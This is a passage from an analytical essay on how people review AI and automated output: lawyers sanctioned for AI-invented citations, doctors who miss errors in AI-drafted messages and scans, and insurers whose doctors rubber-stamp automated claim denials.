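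This arithmetic leaves out what the lawyer believes. If she thinks her tool cannot invent cases, no penalty is large enough to make her check. Tools made for lawyers may encourage that belief. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those products have probably improved since, and not all of their errors were invented cases, but the risk was far from zero.

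The heaviest penalties also tend to depend on how a lawyer responds after someone notices the invented citations. Judge Castel found bad faith in *Mata* partly because of false statements to the court. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. A lawyer who confesses at once can expect to pay less, so the alarming figures overstate the penalty for merely failing to check the citations.

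### Opponents who look, and what they get

The opposing lawyer has a different interest in the citation, because if it is fake, she can discredit the argument and perhaps end the case. She also has to answer the brief, so she will normally look at the decisions it relies on anyway. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points out that checking an opponent's citations was good lawyering before AI, because real cases often did not say what the opponent claimed.

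In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer for one defendant found false citations in a brief by another defendant, Affable. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports 13 fake citations and eight invented quotations attributed to real cases. The lawyer asked Affable's counsel to correct the brief, and wrote to the court when he did nothing. Affable's counsel then filed more false citations. In February 2026 the judge struck out Affable's submissions, entered judgment against it without a trial, and let the lawyers who had reported the false citations apply for their fees.

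In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, so this order probably follows from *Flycatcher*.

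Other awards are smaller. In the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the opponent who spotted the errors submitted a detailed bill and received $8,044.25, which covered her response to the bad brief and to the court's demand for an explanation. Judges sometimes award less than lawyers request. In Puerto Rico, the ABA Journal reported, two solo practitioners filed motions with at least 55 defective citations. Several large firms then asked for nearly $88,000 and received $24,492.

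An opponent who responds late to invented citations may not recover any legal fees. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants noted in a joint brief that the plaintiff had cited non-existent cases. A third defendant, whose own brief had not mentioned them, asked for fees after the court demanded an explanation. The judge refused because nothing showed that this defendant's lawyers had spent any particular time on the non-existent cases.

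These awards cover a lawyer's work on the briefs that turn out to be bad, but not her search through the good ones. If a lookup costs $100 and one opposing brief in 50 contains an invented case, she spends an average of $5,000 on lookups for each bad brief she finds, and a fee award covers only one of those lookups. Her larger reward is the advantage she gains in the case itself. Besides the judgment in *Flycatcher*, Barago describes a Californian dispute in which the judge allowed a party to refile a motion without its fake citations but barred it from replacing them with real ones.

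Nobody seems to have counted how often opponents discover the fake citations and how often judges do. Vaquill's list of the fields in Charlotin's database includes the party, the tool and the penalty, but not who found the fakes. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases came to light through opposing counsel, the court's own investigation or both, and she does not separate them. Someone could settle the question by reading the orders. Barago's article contains more discoveries by opponents than by judges, but she chose her examples to persuade lawyers to check, so they are weak evidence of the proportion. All such evidence is also limited to fakes that somebody caught.

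### Opponents who miss the fakes

In *Noland*, the other side did not notice that 21 of the 23 quotations were false. The court discovered the problem itself, ordered the lawyer responsible to pay it a $10,000 fine, and sent its opinion to the state bar. It refused the opponents' request for legal fees because they had not alerted it to the fakes and apparently learned of them only from its order.

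The opponents might also have won sooner if they had noticed the fake citations. The judges wrote that they could have dismissed the appeal or struck out the brief, but they decided the appeal on the merits, partly because the opponents had answered it on the merits. The opponents still won. When the other side's argument is weak, a lawyer can miss every fake citation and still get the result her client wanted, in which case checking would have saved only fees and time.

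Courts have since become blunter about lawyers who don't check their opponents' citations. In a Minneapolis case in November 2025, a judge called it troubling that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's invented citations, and objected to leaving the court as the final check. The lawyer escaped sanctions because he had cited no fake cases himself. The Seventh Circuit made a similar complaint in March 2026. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, argues in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* (2026) that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope, but he accepts that judges may refuse to help them.

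The same article describes a dispute over custody of a dog in which one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer didn't notice they were fake and cited them in a draft order, which the judge adopted. The opposing lawyer's client then appealed on the ground that the order relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but ruled against him, holding that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the cases.

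### Four signatures and no reader

*Withers*, the Mississippi case, began as a legal-fee dispute between a Louisiana lawyer and the city of Aberdeen. The city's filings cited four decisions that did not exist, and Withers's reply to one of those filings cited two more. Judge Sharion Aycock found the fakes when she tried to look them up. All four lawyers in the dispute learned about them from her December 2025 order.

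Each side had a lead lawyer from another state, who drafted the filings with AI, and a local lawyer, who signed them. Withers's local lawyer discussed the drafts with her colleague but never looked at the citations. The city's local lawyer let his colleague add his signature to documents he had not read. Judge Aycock used the word "rubberstamp" for this, and it is a clear case of nominal review. In June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the lead lawyers $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. Their clients, who had already lost their trial date, had 60 days to find new lawyers.

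Withers's lead lawyer failed to catch the fake case in the motion she was answering, though she had every reason to want to discredit it. She used AI to draft her answer and apparently never read the decisions the motion relied on. Opposing lawyers catch fake citations largely because they have to read the other side's authorities in order to reply. This kind of failure could become common if lawyers use AI to write their replies, because they can then reply without doing that reading.

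Some courts now want lawyers to certify their citations. A 2026 rule in one southern state requires filings to include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm of the two lawyers it suspended, while the Fifth Circuit considered a rule for all its cases but decided against it. A certificate may remind a lawyer who had not thought about the risk, but it adds another signature, and Rule 11 already treats a signature as a certificate. Pfefferkorn raises the idea of having every lawyer in every case declare that AI tools are fallible, but expects that some would sign and still file fake citations.

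The city's lead lawyer was already bound by a rule of this kind, but she ignored her firm's policy of verifying whatever the research software produced. Withers's lead lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi in January 2026 that she had not known AI could invent cases, but Judge Aycock did not believe her. By March she did know, yet while awaiting punishment she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited more non-existent authorities. She admitted that she had not checked those either.

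## Doctors reviewing AI drafts and AI-read scans

A doctor reviewing an AI-written reply to a patient has a vaguer job than a lawyer looking up whether a case exists, because the advice may be wrong, unsuitable for this patient or missing something urgent. Radiologists who read mammograms with AI have a narrower question to answer, whether the image shows signs of cancer. In a simulation, doctors missed most of the serious errors in AI-written messages, but in a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those working without it.

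### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

Many American patients write to their doctors through a website called a patient portal, and software now drafts some of the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested what doctors do when a draft is wrong. They asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 AI-written replies before "sending" them to fictitious patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of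 diabetes.

According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Some may have barely read them, though a doctor can also read a draft carefully and wrongly agree with it. Since at least 65% missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft unchanged, at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in, which is harder to explain as a failure to read the draft.

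The effort of checking doesn't explain much either, since a doctor could have looked up the drug name or the vaccination advice in a minute or so. But 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

All 20 doctors received drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes when writing from scratch. A doctor who doesn't think of ketoacidosis when reading a draft may not think of it unprompted either. The doctors also had almost nothing at stake, because no real patient could be harmed. In a clinic they would have more at stake but probably less time to check each draft.

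### What the review costs in time

The software writes a draft in seconds, so any time saved depends on how long the doctor spends reading and correcting it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, took timings from the computer logs of a Dutch academic hospital. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians answered 919 messages and could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. They started from the draft 58% of the time, but only a quarter of all replies kept a tenth or more of the draft's wording.

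| How the clinician replied | Seconds before starting | Seconds writing or editing | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, at least a tenth kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, almost all discarded | 54 | 100 | 171 |

These are medians, so the first two columns do not add up to the third. Clinicians spent 14 fewer seconds writing and 19 more reading. A typical draft was about 53 words long, which takes roughly 13 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That left little time to consult the patient's record before starting the reply, though clinicians could also check while editing. They chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages.

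*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In a study by Garcia and colleagues, times did not change, but clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message but warns that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations, raises the possibility that editing a draft takes longer than writing the reply.

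If the drafts save little time, doctors may like them because they save effort. Careful checking would offset some of that saving, and doctors would often do it in their own time. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite research in which clinicians spent up to 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, 37% of it outside working hours.

### Why doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and search less for evidence against it. It can affect people who are trying to check carefully, so it differs from skipping a check that isn't worth the effort.

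*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, although no such product existed. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

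The radiologists all had the image in front of them, so easy access to the evidence did not protect them. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary willingness to take advice.

Training does not reliably prevent doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors were given the real recommendations, and the other half were given versions with deliberate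 errors in three of the six cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

Neither group worked without AI, so some of that gap could come from help that the second group never received. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) addresses this by hiding the AI's suggestions from doctors in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses in all of them, but the doctor could see them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a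 matching diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who did not see it.

The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The 39% is more useful because it means that many of the errors doctors appear to copy from a machine are ones they would have made alone. Overall, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, but consultations with it took about 11% longer. The study lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations. The doctors working without the assistant also could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

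### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The AI was often wrong in all these experiments, with errors in 22% of Biro's drafts, 30% of Dratsch's test cases and half of the altered cases in Pakistan. Tools in clinical use usually do better. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues on 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes. They found 1.47% of the sentences were invented, and 44% of those could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, at most about one in five 30-sentence notes would contain an invention that serious.

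People who keep finding nothing tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before calling something a target. That probably explains why people missed rare targets more often in the baggage-screening simulation. Biro and colleagues suspect something similar in their study, where the doctors may have relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. But they did not vary the share of faulty drafts, and nobody seems to have done so with clinical messages or notes.

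When dangerous errors become rarer, patients can be safer even as reviewing the drafts becomes nearly useless. Hu and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4 replies to invented cancer patients in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose doctors catch a third of such drafts, as in Biro's simulation. Of every 1,000 drafts, 70 are dangerous, and doctors catch 23 while 47 reach patients. Now suppose a better model produces only 7 dangerous drafts per 1,000, and doctors catch only a sixth of them because they see them so rarely. About 6 then reach patients, but doctors have reviewed 1,000 drafts to catch about one.

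### The Swedish mammogram trial

Breast cancer is rarer in a screening programme than errors were in any of these experiments. Radiologists in Sweden find it in about five of every 1,000 women screened, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of the second readings.

Software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Springer Medicine, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. Fewer second readings might have meant more missed cancers, so the researchers set a minimum detection rate for safety, which Healthcare in Europe reports as more than three cancers per 1,000 women.

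In the interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, well above the minimum acceptable rate, and 5.1 without it. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings because fewer examinations were read a second time. If every examination in the comparison group was read exactly twice, about one in nine in the AI group was also read twice.

A higher detection rate could mislead if the radiologists were finding harmless cancers and missing dangerous ones. The final analysis therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for about 106,000 women:

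| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more in the AI group, and the upper figure is just below the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. They can say with some confidence that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure and that it found a larger share of cancers at screening. That share was higher for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which is mildly reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never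 have caused trouble.

Automation bias can also go unnoticed when average results are good. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening radiologists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median radiologist found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If the AI missed 10 of every 100 cancers, a fall of that size would mean about three fewer detections among those 10, but the AI would still help overall if its prompts led radiologists to find four more of the other 90. The Swedish result is compatible with such a trade-off, so we can learn little from it about how well the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

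### Endoscopists without their AI

Regular use of AI might also make doctors worse at the work itself, and therefore worse at spotting its errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Randomised trials show that AI helps while it is on. In one that Sánchez describes, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

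Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after it had become part of routine practice. At four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and guessed that over-reliance was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025).

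The study did not assign patients at random, so those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier patients. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection after AI arrived. Sánchez adds that seasonal changes or an existing trend could have contributed, and that three months is too short to tell whether any loss lasts. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system. Later work by Okumura and colleagues offers some evidence against deskilling, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results a reassuring signal.

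Catalini, Hui and Wu expect people to lose experience when AI takes over their routine work. But the Polish doctors kept doing colonoscopies. If the decline is real, they may have lost the habit of searching the whole screen for themselves, which could happen without working fewer hours.

### Why the outcomes differ

Software can draft a reply or score a mammogram for very little, and in both cases the doctor's time costs far more. The high cost ratio therefore doesn't explain why review went badly for the drafted replies but not in the Swedish trial.

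The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Biro and colleagues counted only the drafts they knew to be faulty, while the Swedish researchers counted every cancer, including the many that AI helped to find. A fair comparison would need a trial in which researchers track all the messages doctors send, with and without AI drafts, and count the patients harmed.

The doctors' tasks also differed. A radiologist with AI still reads the mammogram, while a doctor with a draft starts from a finished answer and has to find what might be wrong with it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a spot the doctor can inspect at once, and helps less when it offers a conclusion that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases and those without it scored 74%, even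 though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez calls this explanation an untested hypothesis, and the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that a clear target is not enough. The radiologists in that experiment were also reading mammograms, but they saw a suggested verdict and often adopted it. The typo in the drug name was also a clear target, but only for someone who thought to look for it.

The Swedish trial removed most second readings without a measurable rise in interval cancers, so the second reader probably matters less than it first appears. The benefit seems to have come from a second look, by a person or by software, at an image that a radiologist also read herself. A second doctor could also review AI-written messages, but if each doctor independently missed two-thirds of the errors, 44% would still get through, and more would if both tended to miss the same ones. The clinic would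 also use more time than the drafts saved.

An interval cancer may take two years to appear, but the Swedish researchers could still learn from missed cancers because they counted the later cases and compared them with the earlier readings. Harm from a missed message can appear much sooner, since a child with untreated ketoacidosis will soon be in hospital. That should make errors in messages easier to learn from, but only if the clinic traces the hospital admission back to the message that came before it.

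Doctors who rely on their own experience may also draw the wrong conclusions from it. In experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Their choices had produced evidence that seemed to support the AI. A count of interval cancers across a whole screening programme is harder to distort in this way.

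The difference in time may be the simplest explanation. Screening radiologists read mammograms as their scheduled work, and the trial reduced how many readings they had to do. Messages arrive on top of a doctor's appointments, and nobody reduced their number. Legal exposure seems less likely to explain the gap, because doctors answer for the messages they send as well as the scans they read. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following wrong advice from an AI system or for rejecting advice that turns out to be right.

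A clinic could test whether dedicated time helps doctors catch errors in AI drafts by giving some doctors paid hours for their inbox, having others handle it between other tasks, and planting the same errors in both groups' drafts.

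## Insurance doctors who approve automated denials

A health insurer can gain from an error its doctors miss, unlike a clinic whose doctor misses one in a drafted message. When the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment, it keeps the money unless someone overturns the refusal. Many American states require a doctor to review a refusal made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it, and that doctor usually works for the insurer.

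### 1.2 seconds a claim

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna had a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. A computer compared the codes on each claim with the list. If they didn't match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a company doctor, who signed off denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took about ten seconds. The system was more than a decade old and used rule-based automation, not generative AI.

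Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over those two months.

Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, so extra time alone would not have let them discover that a particular patient needed the test. The review was nominal by design. The doctors also had little reason to slow down, since Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had cleared, and ProPublica mentions no penalty for a denial that was later reversed.

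Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system never stopped anyone from getting care because it ran after treatment. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found the faster-payment explanation hard to believe, since Cigna had been paying these claims before. Two Cigna members later sued in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accused the company of breaking a state rule that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

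### Cheaper to pay than to read

An ordinary denial went through data entry, a nurse and a medical director. Former executives told ProPublica that processing one could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was cheaper for Cigna than denying it. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each review had cost even $200, the change would have lost money.

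The high cost of checking explains why Cigna did not want to read the files, but not what it did with the unread claims. Before PxDx it paid them, and afterwards it denied many of them. Checking cost the same in both periods, but with PxDx Cigna could refuse payment without bearing that cost.

Appeals did little to discourage wrong denials. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose it wrongly denies 100 claims of $350 each, five patients appeal and win, and each appeal costs $300 to handle. Cigna would avoid $35,000 in bills and spend $3,250 on the appeals and repayments, leaving it $31,750 ahead. Fines and lost customers could change that result.

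### A forecast that staff were told to follow

UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and suggests a discharge date. The company used it in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits. In November 2023 the families of two former members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth set targets to keep staff close to its predictions.

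InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts that the news site STAT had reported a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who did not comply. If that is true, reviewers risked their jobs by disagreeing with the forecast and risked much less by agreeing with a wrong one. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

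No court has decided whether the tool wrongly cut off care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. In March 2026, Law360 reported, he ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment. On 1 September a magistrate judge let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). The plaintiffs still had to persuade the court to let them sue on behalf of other members.

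### Contractors who earn a quarter of the savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Six technology companies review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud and waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS encourages the companies to use AI. A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

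According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), CMS pays these contractors for each denial that stands. It takes the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that area, subtracts a discount for the share of claims it was already denying, and pays the contractor 25% of the rest. If the average is $2,000 and the discount is 5%, the contractor receives $475.

| Contractor's decision | What happens next | Contractor receives |
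|---|---|---|
| Approves | Medicare covers the treatment | $0 |
| Denies | Nobody overturns the denial | $475 |
| Denies | The doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins | $0 |
| Denies | Someone wins an appeal after CMS has paid | $475, which CMS then takes back |

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, contractors have an incentive to decide correctly the first time because they must review every resubmission at their own expense. That incentive may be weak. Suppose a denial is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the doctor will resubmit and win, and a second review costs $100. On average, the contractor gains $95 from the chance that the denial stands and spends $80 on the second review, so it still does $15 better than by approving the request.

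CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment from a contractor or expel it. But a poor quality score reduces payments by at most 10%, so in this example a contractor with the worst score would still receive about $428 for a denial that stands. Hanson (2026) points out in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no such incentive, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

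Before any denial on medical grounds, a licensed clinician must review the request and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. The guide does not set a minimum time for this review. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the clinician should have medical documents to read, because requesting doctors must send them.

### Backlogs and blanket approvals

WISeR's contractors were soon overloaded. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records, found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a decision within three. In February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Contractors earn nothing for approvals,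 so Innovaccer would have earned more by denying requests if it had been able to process them.

In the first three months, two other contractors denied more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix, in Washington state, denied more than it approved. CMS wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". These numbers don't show that the denials were wrong, because CMS chose services it believed doctors often overused.

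In May the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have sent the pilot's rules to Congress before they took effect. In July the Senate voted against considering a repeal. The pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### What it costs a patient to object

Patients have the strongest reason to catch a wrong denial, and Nick van Terheyden, whose case ProPublica followed, was unusually well equipped to do so because he is a doctor. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

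Most people would have stopped sooner, and not necessarily because they thought Cigna was right. Suppose an appeal takes six hours, and a patient values her time at $40 an hour and expects a 60% chance of winning back $350. She would spend $240 worth of time for an expected return of $210, so she is better off paying a bill she probably doesn't owe. A Cigna doctor earning $200 an hour would have spent about seven cents' worth of time on the denial.

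Patients with larger bills have more reason to contest a denial but may be less able to. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs paid up to $70,000 of their own money for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Someone recovering from a broken leg in a nursing home may have to leave or pay the bill while she contests the denial. She also needs to know why the insurer refused, and she can't learn that from a letter with only the explanation "not medically necessary."

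Doctors have the medical knowledge to object for their patients, but objecting takes time. Under WISeR, they can ask to discuss a denial with one of the contractor's clinicians. In a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that doctors had reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone for such a conversation.

Some doctors may stop requesting treatments that need prior approval. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study of health records from the first six months of the pilot, WISeR. Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, according to Levin-Scherz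 (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients went without was wasteful or needed. The differences shrank after the first three months, perhaps because doctors learned what the contractors wanted to see.

### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

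When people do appeal, they usually win. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* cites an older report by the federal health department's inspector general, which found a reversal rate of 75%.

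At KFF's rates, 117 of every 1,000 denials lead to an appeal, and about 96 of those, or roughly four in five, end in a reversal. Nobody tests the other 883, so the error rate for all denials is unknown. It could be anywhere from about 10%, if those 883 were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

Appealed denials are probably not typical. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor supplied a document that was missing the first time, so the original decision may have been reasonable. But insurers can uphold wrong denials, as Cigna did on van Terheyden's first appeal.

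The alleged 90% error rate of nH Predict has the same weakness, because the complaint bases it on the share of denials that patients overturned when they contested them. A better method is to draw denials at random and have independent doctors review them. The inspector general did this with denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies issued in one week of June 2019, and found that about 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate, but at 13%, 3.2 million denials a year would still include more than 400,000 wrong ones.

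Nobody can yet do even the cruder calculation for WISeR. The members of Congress asked CMS in their June letter how often doctors and patients appeal the pilot's denials and how often those appeals succeed.

### What a required signature changes

PxDx shows fairly directly what can happen when a rule requires a human decision but sets no standard for it. Many states required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna used the system, and a former executive told ProPublica that Cigna's lawyers had approved the system. Under such rules, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in about 100 hours, and patients would have been little worse off if the computer had sent the letters itself.

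California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another qualified professional. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. A doctor who never saw the patient's records, as in PxDx, would have trouble meeting that standard. But the law sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who glances at the file for ten seconds is much harder to fault. The law also would not apply to nH Predict or WISeR, because federal law governs Medicare coverage.

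Human review may still change some decisions. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine cites a Washington Post analysis of WISeR in Texas, in which the approval rate rose from 62% to 84% after human review. If the contractor's clinicians made that difference before any denials went out, they overturned 58% of the software's refusals, even though every approval cost their employer a possible payment. That would be hard to explain if they were only signing what the software gave them. They could still have missed other wrong refusals because of automation bias or lack of time.

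A promise of human review can also help patients in court. Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The judge let the plaintiffs seek internal records because they disputed whether the company had kept that promise.

Regulators could look for reviews done in name only, without waiting for a lawsuit, by asking insurers which records each reviewer opened, for how long, and how often the reviewer overruled the software. Cigna was already collecting some of this data in monthly scorecards, which showed that one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. That is about six a minute, even if she did nothing else for eight hours every working day.

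## Security reports sent to the curl project

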